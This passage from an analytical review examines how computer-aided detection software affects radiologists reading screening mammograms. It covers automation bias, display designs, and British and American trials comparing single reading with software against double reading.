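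A stricter design, often called interactive CAD, shows nothing until the reader points to a suspicious place. The software then reveals its mark there, if it has one, usually with a confidence score. Readers can't be reassured at the start by an image without marks, and a reader who never asks is in effect reading alone. But if a reader asks about a faint tumour that the software has missed, no mark appears, which may lead the reader to dismiss it. Interactive CAD should therefore protect the reader's search from the software's errors better than it protects the decision about what the reader finds. In one eye-tracking experiment with this kind of display, readers' decisions about the prompts depended mainly on the confidence value beside each one, and less on the overall score for the image. This suggests that the software's answers do influence readers who ask for them.

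Another option is to show the software's output only after the reader has recorded a decision. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test of this by Filippo Pesapane, of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, and colleagues. Six radiologists rated 200 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's suggested categories by one step. When the wrong suggestion came first, the radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When it came after their own decision, they changed a correct rating to the wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

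Deciding first therefore gave little protection, and the two percentages may overstate even that. The radiologists might have made some of the 65 errors anyway, but in each of the 61 they had already written down the right answer and then abandoned it. Recording a first opinion does, however, show what a reader thought before seeing the software's advice, so a programme can at least count the correct opinions that its readers give up.

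Readers may revise an opinion without looking at the image again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents gave their reasons for changing assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, some said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as many said that they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

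### Explaining the advice

Pesapane's experiment produced its best result with heatmaps, coloured overlays that show which parts of the image most influenced the network. With a heatmap, radiologists followed wrong advice in 17.8% of readings instead of 36.1% when the advice came first, and in 17.2% instead of 33.9% when it came second. The least experienced pair improved most, from 41.7% to 20.0% when the advice came first. The most experienced pair still followed wrong advice in about one case in six.

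Heatmaps may not help as much with cancers that software really misses. The radiologists read the images in three sessions, first alone, then with the suggestions and finally with the heatmaps as well, so by the last session they may have benefited from having seen the images twice before. The sessions were at least a month apart, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

A more serious problem is that the planted errors may have been easier to spot than real ones. The researchers changed the suggested category, but the heatmap presumably still came from the original network. If so, a suggestion altered from suspicious to benign would have appeared beside a heatmap highlighting the tumour, and an alert radiologist could have noticed the contradiction. When a network really misses a cancer, its heatmap will probably highlight some other place or nothing in particular, so the reader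 gets no warning.

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study with 15 mammograms, reported less encouraging results for explanations. It varied how much radiologists were told about the reasons for each suggestion. In a second experiment, some radiologists first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both. Neither approach did much to stop them from following incorrect suggestions, and a general warning about AI does not identify the particular examinations that the software has got wrong.

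### When the software has nothing to report

The number of cancers people miss depends partly on what the screen shows when the software finds no cancer. Psychologists have tested this with written messages displayed beside mammograms. In one arrangement, a message appeared only when the software suspected cancer. In another, every mammogram had a message saying whether cancer was present. People missed fewer cancers when the message appeared only as an alert and its wording was definite, but they still relied on the software too much.

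This is the only display choice tested here with direct evidence of fewer missed cancers. Putting the marks behind a click did not help, and the heatmap experiment counted wrong categories of every kind, not just missed cancers. The finding also makes sense, since "no cancer" is more reassuring than no message. But many current products give every examination a score or a risk category, which in effect gives an all-clear to most of the women screened, including a few who have cancer.

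Software could instead indicate when its readings may be unreliable. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system, presented at a radiology conference at the end of 2026, that tells the radiologist how reliable its reading of each mammogram is. Its reported sensitivity was 93%, and 94.6% of the examinations it passed as negative were free of cancer. The second figure must come from a set with many more cancers than ordinary screening, where more than 99% of all women screened are free of cancer. Neither figure shows whether readers catch more of the cancers that the software misses. They would do so only if the software rated its readings of those cancers as unreliable. If it rated them as reliable, it would mislead readers more than software that gives no rating.

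### Deference to people and to software

Readers can also defer to a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader saw a first opinion from either a person or software. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from software. Second readers were apparently more willing to overrule software than a colleague, although they also dismissed a few cancers that the software had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was still lower with the software (80.8% versus 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen.

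This is compatible with Taib's result. Overruling an opinion is a deliberate act, and a second reader who knows that the job is to check the first opinion may judge it more critically than someone using software as an assistant would. According to RSNA, which publishes *Radiology*, Dratsch suggested that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. Giving them a clearly separate opinion to check might be one way to do that.

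Even critical readers need to know how reliable the software is, and its reliability can change without their noticing. Hall quotes an editorial on Taib's study in which Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that experienced radiologists who are used to good results may overlook a decline after an update to the software or the mammography machine. The British readers in the 2004 experiment had overlooked such a decline. Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its system on a separate set of images that represents its own patients. This would reveal a decline in the software, but the institution would have to include its readers in the test to find out whether they still catch what the software misses.

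## Trials of one reader with marking software against two readers

In programmes where two people already read every mammogram, the practical question was whether marking software could replace one of them. Experiments on selected images could not answer this because they don't show how many cancers a screening service would find. In the 2000s, British researchers therefore compared one reader using software with two readers on ordinary screening examinations. The results depend on how much the second reader contributes, because the software had to make up for that reader's absence.

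### What a second person adds

The largest count comes from CO-OPS, a trial in English screening centres that tested whether the order in which readers go through a batch of mammograms affects what they find. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) used a year of its records, covering 805,206 women. Only the second reader spotted 627 of the 7,055 cancers found, an increase of 9.8% on the other 6,428. The extra invasive cancers were smaller on average (14.2 mm, compared with 16.7 mm) and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. A larger share of the extra cancers (30.5%, compared with 22.0%) were ductal carcinoma in situ, which has not grown beyond the milk ducts. Finding these cancers early may have spared some women serious illness, but other women might never have been harmed by theirs.

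English double reading also results in fewer recalls than single reading would. The first readers wanted to recall 38,295 women, and the second readers' choices raised the total to 49,857. Arbitration then cut it to 32,863. Some of the 16,994 women the arbitrators decided not to recall probably had cancer, and the figure of 627 excludes any of those cancers that only the second reader had noticed.

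Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, measured the effect of a second reader without arbitration. Two Dutch radiologists independently read each of 99,013 examinations, and the programme recalled a woman if either radiologist wanted to. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second found 82 more, an increase of 13%. The second reader also caused 530 recalls of women without cancer, about 6.5 for each extra cancer found.

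Both counts may overstate how much the second reader adds. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might read differently when they know a colleague will check their work. If they take less care in that situation, a radiologist reading alone would miss fewer cancers than the first of two readers does.

### Two people also miss the same cancers

The CO-OPS records also show whether two people miss cancers independently. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) reports results for 382,490 women whose second reader was blinded, with the first reader's decision hidden by the computer. Of the 3,355 cancers the service found in this group, the first reader had flagged 3,066 and the second 3,226. If each cancer was flagged by at least one reader, both flagged 2,937, only the first flagged 129 and only the second flagged 289.

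The second reader missed 129 of the 3,066 cancers that the first had found, or 4.2%. If the misses were independent, the second reader would also have missed 4.2% of the cancers that the first had missed, so both would have missed about 13. But 724 of the women whom the service did not recall had an interval cancer within three years.

Most of those 724 cancers were probably invisible at the time. Gilbert and colleagues cite reviews in which 16% to 27% of interval cancers showed some abnormality on the earlier films. At that rate, between 116 and 195 of the 724 would have been visible, which is at least nine times the expected number. One reader may have flagged some of these before the arbitrators dismissed them, but that would explain the excess only if it happened to about nine in ten of the visible cancers. Two trained readers who cannot see each other's opinions are therefore far from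 independent, so software does not have to be independent of its reader for the pair to match two readers.

### When the second reader can see the first opinion

A first reader's decision can also influence the second reader, much as software prompts can. In two-thirds of the CO-OPS examinations that Cooper and colleagues analysed, the second reader could see the first reader's decision. The table compares these readings with the blinded ones. The row on cancers found only by the second reader is calculated from the published counts.

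| | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader disagreed when the first wanted a recall | 38.6% | 33.0% |
| Women recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancers found only by the second reader, per 1,000 women | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Sensitivity, counting interval cancers for three years | 82.4% | 82.6% |

Second readers were more likely to recall a woman when they could see that the first reader wanted to recall her. Cases often skip arbitration when both readers agree, so copying a recall can send a healthy woman for tests that an arbitrator would have spared her. But second readers don't seem to have copied the first reader's decisions not to recall. At women's first screens, second readers recalled 2.3% of the women the first reader had passed, and found just as many cancers the first reader had missed, whether or not they could see the first reader's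 decision.

The comparison is mostly between different centres. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, although they had no earlier opinion to see in either case. Cooper and colleagues suggest that first readers may have behaved differently when they expected a colleague to see their decision, or that the centres differed.

A Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and others had a better design because the same programme alternated monthly between blinded and unblinded reading. Cooper and colleagues report that its sensitivity was 83.1% with blinded reading and 75.5% with unblinded reading. Interval cancers were also less common with blinded reading, at 1.5 per 1,000 women compared with 2.1.

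This programme recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall, so a second reader who copied the first reader's recall did not affect the outcome. Unless the first readers changed their behaviour, the unblinded second readers must have found fewer of the cancers that the first readers had missed. Knowing that a colleague had judged a mammogram normal apparently reassured them, much as the absence of a mark reassured readers in the software experiments.

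The rules for disagreements may explain why this happened in the Netherlands and not in England. An English second reader who disagrees with an all-clear sends the case to an arbitrator, while a Dutch one sent the woman to hospital. Dutch readers may therefore have wanted to be more certain before disagreeing. This is a guess, but it suggests that a programme can make it easier for readers to disagree with an earlier opinion by limiting the consequences of disagreement.

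### From old films to ordinary screening

In 2005, Khoo and others published the first British comparison on current screening films, which covered 6,111 women. The software raised a single reader's sensitivity by 1.3 percentage points, while a second reader raised it by 8.2 points. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, give the resulting sensitivities as 91.5% with software and 98.4% with two readers. Nobody had yet followed the women long enough to count interval cancers, so these are percentages of the cancers already known. There were only about 60 known cancers, and two readers found about four more than one reader with software, a difference that could be due to chance.

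Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen led two larger studies, CADET I and CADET II. In CADET I, which also supplied Gilbert's figures on unprompted cancers, readers with the software reread about 10,000 old mammograms. The researchers compared their decisions with those of the two people who had originally read each mammogram in 1996. According to *CAD boosts single reading of mammograms* (Ridley, 2006), the reader with software found 25 cancers that the original pair had missed and missed 10 that the pair had found.

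The result looks excellent for the software, but the readers knew that the set contained extra cancers and that no woman would be called back on their decision. They chose to recall about a third more women than the original readers had. At one of the two centres, the single reader also discussed doubtful cases with a colleague. Arney (2008) explains in *The CADET trial* that the researchers worried about radiologists recalling too readily outside a real clinic, so they moved on to a trial in the screening service.

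For CADET II, researchers recruited 31,057 women in Nottingham, Manchester and Coventry in 2006 and 2007. They randomly assigned batches of films rather than individual women (Gilbert, 2008, *CADET 2 results/computer-aided detection update*). Two readers without software read the films of 1,152 women, and one reader with software read those of 1,182. The other 28,723 women had their films read both ways, so that researchers could compare the two regimens on the same films. The 27 readers were 17 radiologists, eight radiographers and two other breast clinicians, all with at least six years' experience. When two readers disagreed, a third reader or another pair arbitrated.

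Gilbert's team reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) that double reading found 199 of the 227 cancers in the large group and one reader with software found 198.

| | Known cancers found by two readers | Known cancers found by one reader with software | Women recalled by two readers | Women recalled by one reader with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
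| Khoo (2005) | 98.4% | 91.5% | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| CADET I (2006) | 42.6% | 49.1% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| CADET II (2008) | 87.7% | 87.2% | 3.4% | 3.9% |

The sensitivities cannot be compared between rows, because CADET I included cancers found years after the mammogram and the other studies had little follow-up. CADET II gives the best evidence, since its readers were making real decisions about current patients.

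One reader with software recalled more women than two readers did in all three studies, but this may be due to the lack of an arbitrator rather than the software's false marks. In CO-OPS, where nobody used software, the first readers wanted to recall 17% more women than the service did after arbitration. In CADET II, the reader with software recalled about 15% more than the arbitrated pair, so the lack of an arbitrator could explain the whole difference. Gilbert told AuntMinnie for *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008) that programmes using the software should add arbitration to keep recalls down. A second person would then have to review some of the examinations.

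### What the equal totals hide

The two regimens in CADET II found nearly the same number of cancers, but not all in the same women. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography CAD recalls baffle CADET II researchers*, both regimens found the same 170 cancers, the two readers found another 29 that the reader with software missed, and the reader with software found another 28 that the two readers missed. A quarter of these 227 women would therefore have had their cancer found under one regimen but missed under the other.

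Not all 57 of those disagreements can be attributed to the software. Experts often disagree with their own earlier readings, so two separate double readings of the same films would also find some different cancers. CADET II did not repeat the double reading, so nobody knows how many disagreements that would have produced.

The marks give a better idea of what happened. The software had correctly marked 68% of the cancers that only the two readers found. AuntMinnie's wording for the other group is muddled, but it fits the totals only if the software had marked 84% of the cancers that only its user found. Applied to the 29 and 28 cancers, those shares give roughly these numbers:

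| Cancers found by one regimen only | Software had marked the cancer | Software had not marked it |
|---|---|---|
| Found only by two readers | 20 | 9 |
| Found only by one reader with software | 24 | 4 |

The reader with software did slightly better than the pair on marked cancers and worse on unmarked ones, and the two differences nearly cancelled out. The worse result on unmarked cancers could arise even if the missing marks misled no one, because when the software marks nothing, the trial compares one person with two, and two should find more cancers. The difference could also easily be chance, since so few unmarked cancers were in dispute.

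The reader with software still recalled well over half of the cancers that the software left unmarked, on either of two estimates of their number. Gilbert called this "in some ways quite reassuring". AuntMinnie gives the software's overall sensitivity as 80%, which would mean that it left about 45 of the 227 cancers unmarked. Its sensitivity for each type of cancer implies a smaller number, about 25 of the 201 cancers with complete data. But the true share of unmarked cancers that readers caught must be lower, because the trial counted only cancers that at least one regimen found. The 227 exclude any cancer that the software left unmarked and all three readers missed.

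The software had correctly marked most of the cancers that the reader using it missed. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored* reports that readers ignored correct marks on 16 cancers. They were more likely to do so when the signs were subtle, ignoring the marks on 12 of 31 such cancers. In these cases, the reader looked at the marked spot and was not persuaded. A second reader can explain a suspicion in discussion or take the case to an arbitrator, whereas the software marks a spot without giving a reason.

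### Which cancers each regimen missed

Jonathan James and others reviewed the CADET II films to see whether each regimen missed particular kinds of cancer. Yee (2010), in *Double readers top CAD in finding breast tissue deformities*, gives their counts for the 219 cancers of known type:

| Main sign on the mammogram | Found by both | Only two readers | Only one reader with software |
|---|---|---|---|
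| Mass | 116 | 13 | 16 |
| Calcification | 41 | 6 | 7 |
| Parenchymal deformity | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Asymmetric density | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Two readers without the software did almost as well on calcifications as one reader with it, even though the software marked all of them. James had expected the reader with software to do especially well on calcifications because of those marks. Marks add little where people already find most of the cancers, as the sequential model predicts.

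The clearest difference is in parenchymal deformities, where the tissue looks pulled out of shape but has no obvious central lump. Two readers found 13 of the 14 cancers of this kind, and one reader with software found seven. The software marked only half of the 14, and Yee explains that its algorithm needed a dense centre, which these cancers lack. On this account, the reader missed the deformities because the software had not marked them.

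The figures on ignored marks do not support that explanation. Readers found three of the seven deformities that the software had marked correctly, ignoring the other four marks, and found four of the seven that it had not marked. These numbers are tiny, but they give no sign that marks helped readers find this kind of cancer or that readers missed it for lack of a mark. Double reading probably did better because two people were looking for signs that are hard to see.

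Even the overall difference may be partly due to chance. The two readers found seven of the eight deformities that only one regimen found, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in 14. The software seemed to help with asymmetric densities, but there were only six of them. A programme choosing between the regimens could take these results as a warning that one reader with the software may miss deformities, but not as a reliable estimate of how many.

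### What an equivalence trial can show

CADET II was an equivalence trial, designed to show that any difference between two methods is too small to matter. Stephen Duffy, a cancer-screening researcher on the project, said in Cancer Research UK's *Mammograms read by computers will boost cancer detection and reduce doctors' workload* (2008) that it was now possible to say "for certain" that the software matched standard practice.

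The trial is too imprecise to establish that one reader with software detects as many cancers as two readers. Sensitivity differed by half a percentage point, but Azavedo and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval from 7.4 points in favour of two readers to 6.6 points in favour of the software. With 227 cancers, the software could therefore have led to anything from about 17 fewer detections to about 15 more. In CO-OPS, 8.9% of the cancers found were detected only by the second reader, which would be about 18 of the 199 that two readers found in this trial. The trial thus only just rules out the possibility that a reader with software does no better than a single reader without it.

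The trial also had no group of similar readers working alone without the software, so it could not isolate what the marks contributed. One reader with software did about as well as two readers, but some of that success may have come from the reader rather than the marks. The readers were experienced, and a single reader who knows that the decision won't go to an arbitrator may recall doubtful cases more readily.

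Each reader in the main group also had the backup of two other people reading the same films. The two small groups could have shown whether readers behaved differently without that backup, but there were only 12 cancers in the one with double reading and eight in the one with single reading and software, far too few to tell.

The missing follow-up affects the sensitivities more than the comparison. Both regimens missed every interval cancer in the large group, so counting these cancers would not favour either one. If they were as common as in CO-OPS, they would add about 50 cancers over three years and lower the sensitivity of both regimens from about 87% to about 71%.

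A regimen could also match another's total while finding more of the cancers that the software marks and fewer of those it doesn't. CADET II was too small to measure such a trade-off. If two readers find twice as many of the disputed unmarked cancers as one reader with the software, a rough calculation suggests that a trial would need around 140,000 women to have a good chance of confirming it. Even then, the trial could not show whether the difference arose because the marks misled the single reader or because the other regimen had an extra person.

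### Why two reviews preferred the second person

Paul Taylor and Henry Potts, who had both worked on the earlier British trial of the ImageChecker, came to a less favourable view of the software in the same year. Their *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection* (2008) pooled 10 studies that compared one reader with and without software, and 17 that compared one reader with two. The full paper, *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, gives the results as odds ratios, where a value above 1 means more cancers found, or more women recalled, than with one reader without software.

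| Added to a single reader | Cancers found (95% confidence interval) | Women recalled (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader with arbitration | 1.02 to 1.15 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Marking software | 0.96 to 1.13 | 1.09 to 1.12 |

Taylor and Potts concluded that there were "strong grounds" for preferring two readers with arbitration. Their evidence is much stronger for recalls than for cancer detection. A second reader reduced recalls and software increased them, although the effect varied a great deal between studies. The estimated gain in cancers detected was about 8% from a second reader and 4% from software, but the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Only the gain from a second reader is statistically significant, but this does not show that it is larger than the gain from software.

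CADET II compared one reader using software directly with double reading, whereas Taylor and Potts had to compare two sets of studies carried out in different places with different readers. A direct comparison on the same films is usually more trustworthy. But CADET II had no single readers working without software, so it could not measure how much the software added to one person's work, as the ten software studies did. For the same reason, the reviews could not have included it in their comparison of readers with and without software.

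The results also contradict each other less than the conclusions do. If a second reader increases the number of cancers found by 8% and software increases it by 4%, then when two readers find 199 cancers, one reader with software should find about 191. Finding 198 instead could easily be due to chance. Both sets of results are compatible with software giving a single reader some help, but perhaps less than a second reader would.

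In a 2012 review for Sweden's health technology agency, Azavedo and colleagues found insufficient evidence that one reader with software was at least as accurate as two readers. They screened 1,049 abstracts and found four relevant studies, all of low quality except CADET II. In two of the others, both American, one reader with software found slightly fewer cancers than two readers, but the differences were not statistically significant. Azavedo's group also questioned whether CADET II's results would hold for less experienced readers. Matthew Wallis of Addenbrooke's Hospital reported that the least experienced readers in that trial found the most cancers when using software but also recalled more women.

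### Britain kept its second readers

In 2005 Taylor and colleagues wrote that their experiment did not justify adding the software to the national programme, but that evaluations of newer tools in routine use were under way and deserved careful attention. After CADET II, the trial's sponsors expected the software to free enough readers to help extend screening to more age groups. The savings from fewer readings would have to cover the cost of the equipment and the extra recalls. *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography* assumed in its main analysis that the two regimens found equally many cancers, and compared only their costs per 1,000 women. A separate analysis addressed the uncertainty about cancer detection.

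Some clinics outside Britain switched to single reading with software. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD with single reader works for breast screening, Spanish say* (2014) describes a Spanish institution that did so on condition that the readers were experienced radiologists. The British programme did not switch. CADET II had tested software on scanned films, but the 46 English centres in CO-OPS were using digital mammography by the time it began in 2012. All of them still had two people read each examination.

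## Marking software in routine use in the United States

Britain kept its second readers, while many American clinics bought marking software. Their records cover millions of mammograms and show how radiologists read outside an experiment. Because nobody assigned the software at random, a difference in results between mammograms read with and without it may come from differences in the women, clinics or radiologists.

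### How the software spread

The software was approved in 1998, but in 2001 American radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Congress then required Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, to cover it, and Medicare raised its payment in 2002. According to AuntMinnie, *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) found from Medicare claims that radiologists used the software on 39% of the programme's screening mammograms in 2004 and 74% in 2008. Among clinics with digital equipment, 91.4% used it in 2008 and 92.3% in 2016, according to Radiology Business.

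By 2015 Medicare was paying about $7 per examination for the software and many private insurers more than $20, which came to over $400 million a year. *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (Yee, 2008) reported that insurers had already threatened to cut these payments after an unfavourable study in 2007. Joshua Fenton, who led that study, argued in a 2015 editorial that Medicare should stop paying for the software (Imaging Technology News, 2015). Since 2017 Medicare has paid the same fee for a mammogram whether or not the clinic uses software.

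The software became routine before anyone knew how well it worked in ordinary clinics. Elmore and Carney point out in *Computer-aided detection of breast cancer* that the FDA had relied on tests with old images and an unusually high share of cancers, and they call for research to continue after approval.

### Recording a decision before and after the marks

In 2001, Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey in Texas published the most encouraging early result. One of two radiologists read each mammogram without the software, then looked at the marks and decided again. Health Imaging's *CAD marches forward* reports that among 12,860 women, the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7% and the number of cancers found rose by 19.5%. That increase works out at 49 cancers instead of 41, and almost all the extra ones were at an early stage. According to CancerNetwork, Freer told a radiology conference that no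 other new method had raised the clinic's detection rate by 20% at one time.

This design has the advantage of comparing two decisions by the same reader about the same woman, but it can hardly show a fall in the number of cancers found. The makers instruct readers not to drop a suspicion because a mark is missing. Readers who follow this instruction can only add recalls after seeing the marks, so the number of cancers found cannot fall. Even marks placed at random would show a benefit if one happened to bring a reader back to an overlooked tumour. Some of the gain may also come from looking twice, and measuring that share would require a comparison with a second look without marks.

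The design also hides the harm that the laboratory experiments tested for. If a radiologist misses a faint cancer because they expected a mark and the software did not place one, the study records a miss at both readings and does not count it against the software.

Robert Nishikawa of the University of Chicago, who defends the software, accepts that expecting marks could distort the first reading. In a talk reported by AuntMinnie (2011), he said that busy radiologists might only glance at the mammogram before turning on the marks, which would exaggerate the benefit. They might also read with extra care to avoid looking worse than the software in a published study, which would make the benefit look smaller. Readers cannot tell from the published results which happened. If radiologists in Texas missed eight cancers because their first reading was slightly careless, that would account for the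 whole gain.

Nishikawa saw a partial remedy in a study by Gilbert's group that withheld the software's output in a small fraction of cases. Readers knew that their first opinion might be the only one, so they had a reason to form it carefully. Across seven large studies that recorded readers' decisions before and after they saw the output, Nishikawa calculated that the software had increased cancers found by 9.3% and recalls by 12.4%. The increase in cancers found is much smaller than the one in Texas, and the objections to the design apply to most of it.

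### Before and after a clinic installs the software

Another approach is to compare a clinic's results before and after it starts using the software. This can reveal a loss as well as a gain, because the earlier readers did not know that any marks were coming. David Gur and others published such a comparison in 2004, covering 24 academic radiologists and 115,571 screening mammograms. They found almost no change:

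| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 56,432 | 59,139 |
| Women recalled | 11.39% | 11.40% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 3.49 | 3.55 |

The detection rate rose by 1.7% (95% confidence interval, −11% to +19%). Gur's results therefore conflict with the Texas figure but not with Nishikawa's 9.3%. Among the seven radiologists who read the most mammograms, the detection rate fell from 3.61 to 3.49 per 1,000 with the software. Since the rate for the whole group rose, the rate for the other 17 must have risen. If the busiest readers were also the best, this fits the British trial's suggestion that marks help weaker readers more than strong ones, but the changes are small enough to be due to chance.

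Nishikawa objects that detection rate is the wrong measure for such comparisons. Suppose 100 new cancers appear each year and another 20 remain that readers missed the year before. Readers find 100 of these 120 and miss 20, so the next year is the same. Software then halves the misses to 10, and readers find 110 cancers in its first year. The next year only 110 cancers are present, and readers again miss 10, so the number found returns to 100. The software helps readers find some cancers a year earlier, but after the first year it doesn't increase the number found annually.

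The argument is sound if every missed cancer is found at the next screen, but some grow into lumps that the woman or her doctor notices first. Software that detected these at screening would permanently raise the number found there and reduce interval cancers. The first year's increase should also be visible if the records begin when the software is introduced. Gur's records covered about three years in all, so many of the women in the second group were probably having their first examination with software.

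Matthew Gromet's study of a large practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, seemed to answer the critics. The practice had two people read each mammogram until 2003, then changed to one reader with software. The same nine radiologists did the single readings and the first reading of each pair. The first four columns below come from Yee and from Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast screening trial favors computer-aided detection* (2008). The last is the detection rate divided by the sensitivity, which gives the number of cancers eventually found, including those the readers missed.

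| | Women recalled | Sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 | Known cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of two readers | 10.2% | 81.4% | 4.12 | 5.06 |
| Both readers | 11.9% | 88.0% | 4.46 | 5.07 |
| One reader with software | 10.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 | 4.65 |

Sensitivity was nine percentage points higher for one reader with software than for the first of two readers, but the reader with software found only 2% more cancers per 1,000 women. The two arrangements differed mainly in the number of known cancers. When two people read each mammogram, the second reader found cancers that the first had missed, which lowered the first reader's measured sensitivity. After 2003 there was no second reader, so a cancer missed by the reader with software might not be found until a later screen, too late to count as a miss.

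If none of the second reader's extra cancers had been found during follow-up, the first reader's sensitivity would have appeared to be about 87%, and the gain from the software would shrink from nine percentage points to about three. The later group of women may also have had fewer cancers. Diagnostic Imaging reported that reading with software was more sensitive than double reading, but the two readers found 6% more cancers per 1,000 women and recalled more women.

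### Comparing clinics that bought it with clinics that did not

The 2007 study by Fenton and others was the first to follow a large number of women through many ordinary clinics. Its data came from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammography records to cancer registries. The researchers had complete data on 222,135 women and 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities installed the ImageChecker during that time.

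| The seven facilities | Before the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 examinations | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The evidence of harm to healthy women is much firmer than any conclusion about missed cancers. The increases in recalls and biopsies were well beyond chance, but the gain in sensitivity was not. Only 156 women screened with the software were diagnosed with cancer within a year, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity with the software is wide, from 77% to 89%. Fenton's group estimated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms to measure the effect on sensitivity reliably.

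Critics quoted by Yee complained that the radiologists in Fenton's study were new to the software. Those radiologists had read an average of 821 mammograms with it, compared with 13,201 for Gromet's. Fenton's group left out the first three months at each facility to test for a short learning period, and specificity with the software still looked just as poor, though this does not exclude slower learning. Gromet's radiologists recalled only slightly more women with the software than the first of two readers had, and by then they may have become used to dismissing its false marks.

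Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, argues that comparing sensitivity between separate groups hides much of the software's benefit. Levman imagines a centre that finds 800 cancers a year, while another 200 appear after a negative mammogram. Its measured sensitivity is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Software then finds 100 more cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected until the next screen. Measured sensitivity rises only to 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8%, although the centre is finding 12.5% more cancers. The original figure left out those 100 missed cancers because the women were recorded as healthy. Including them would have lowered it to 72.7%.

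Levman is right that this error can make the measured gain far too small. But it cannot turn a gain into a loss, because adding the same number of cancers to both the number found and the total always raises sensitivity, however slightly. Levman suggests that the error may help explain why facilities with software had lower sensitivity than facilities without it in Fenton's next study. The error alone cannot explain that result, so either the facilities differed in some other way or the software did harm.

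That next study, published in 2011, was much larger. It covered 684,956 women and more than 1.6 million film mammograms at 90 facilities, 25 of which had adopted the software, according to MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011). After adjustment for differences between the women, the odds of correctly clearing a woman without cancer were 13% lower with the software. The odds of detecting a cancer were 6% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

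The 2011 study also examined whether cancers were smaller and less advanced when found with the software, which Nishikawa considers the proper measure. The odds that an invasive cancer was at stage I, or that it measured 15 millimetres or less, were slightly lower with the software, but neither difference was significant. This is stronger evidence against a large benefit than the unchanged detection rate, because finding cancers earlier should mean they are smaller when found, even if the yearly total stays the same.

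The software seemed to increase detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, which often shows up as calcifications. At Fenton's seven original facilities, it rose from 28% to 37% of the cancers found. Levman takes this change as a sign that the software was catching cancers before they became invasive. That could be true for some women, but it cannot explain why these facilities also found fewer invasive cancers, a decrease that could have been due to chance. They had used the software for an average of only 18 months, too short a time for many of the newly found cases to have become invasive, and some might never have become invasive at all.

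### The same radiologists with and without software

In 2015 Constance Lehman and others published a study of 625,625 digital screening mammograms from the same consortium. 271 radiologists at 66 facilities had read the mammograms, which dated from 2003 to 2009. Digital images removed the need to scan films, and most radiologists had time to get used to the software. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results.

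Of the 271 radiologists, 107 had read some mammograms with the software and some without, mostly because they worked at more than one site. Comparing each radiologist's readings with and without the software removes the effect of fixed differences in skill between radiologists, which none of the comparisons between facilities could do.

| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| All radiologists: mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
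| All radiologists: sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| All radiologists: specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| The 107 who did both: mammograms | 337,572 | 45,990 |
| The 107 who did both: sensitivity | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| The 107 who did both: specificity | 90.7% | 89.6% |

Across all radiologists, the software made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity, and they found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations with or without it. But the 107 radiologists who read both with and without the software missed more cancers when they used it. Their odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with the software (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

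Of the results from routine records, this one is the closest to the experiments in which readers missed more cancers when the software gave no mark. It is fragile because it depends on about 15 cancers. At the study's overall rate of about five cancers per 1,000 examinations, the mammograms that the 107 radiologists read without software included roughly 230 cancers, of which they missed about 24. With the miss rate they had when using software, they would have missed about 39. Lehman's group advised caution because the result came from a subgroup.

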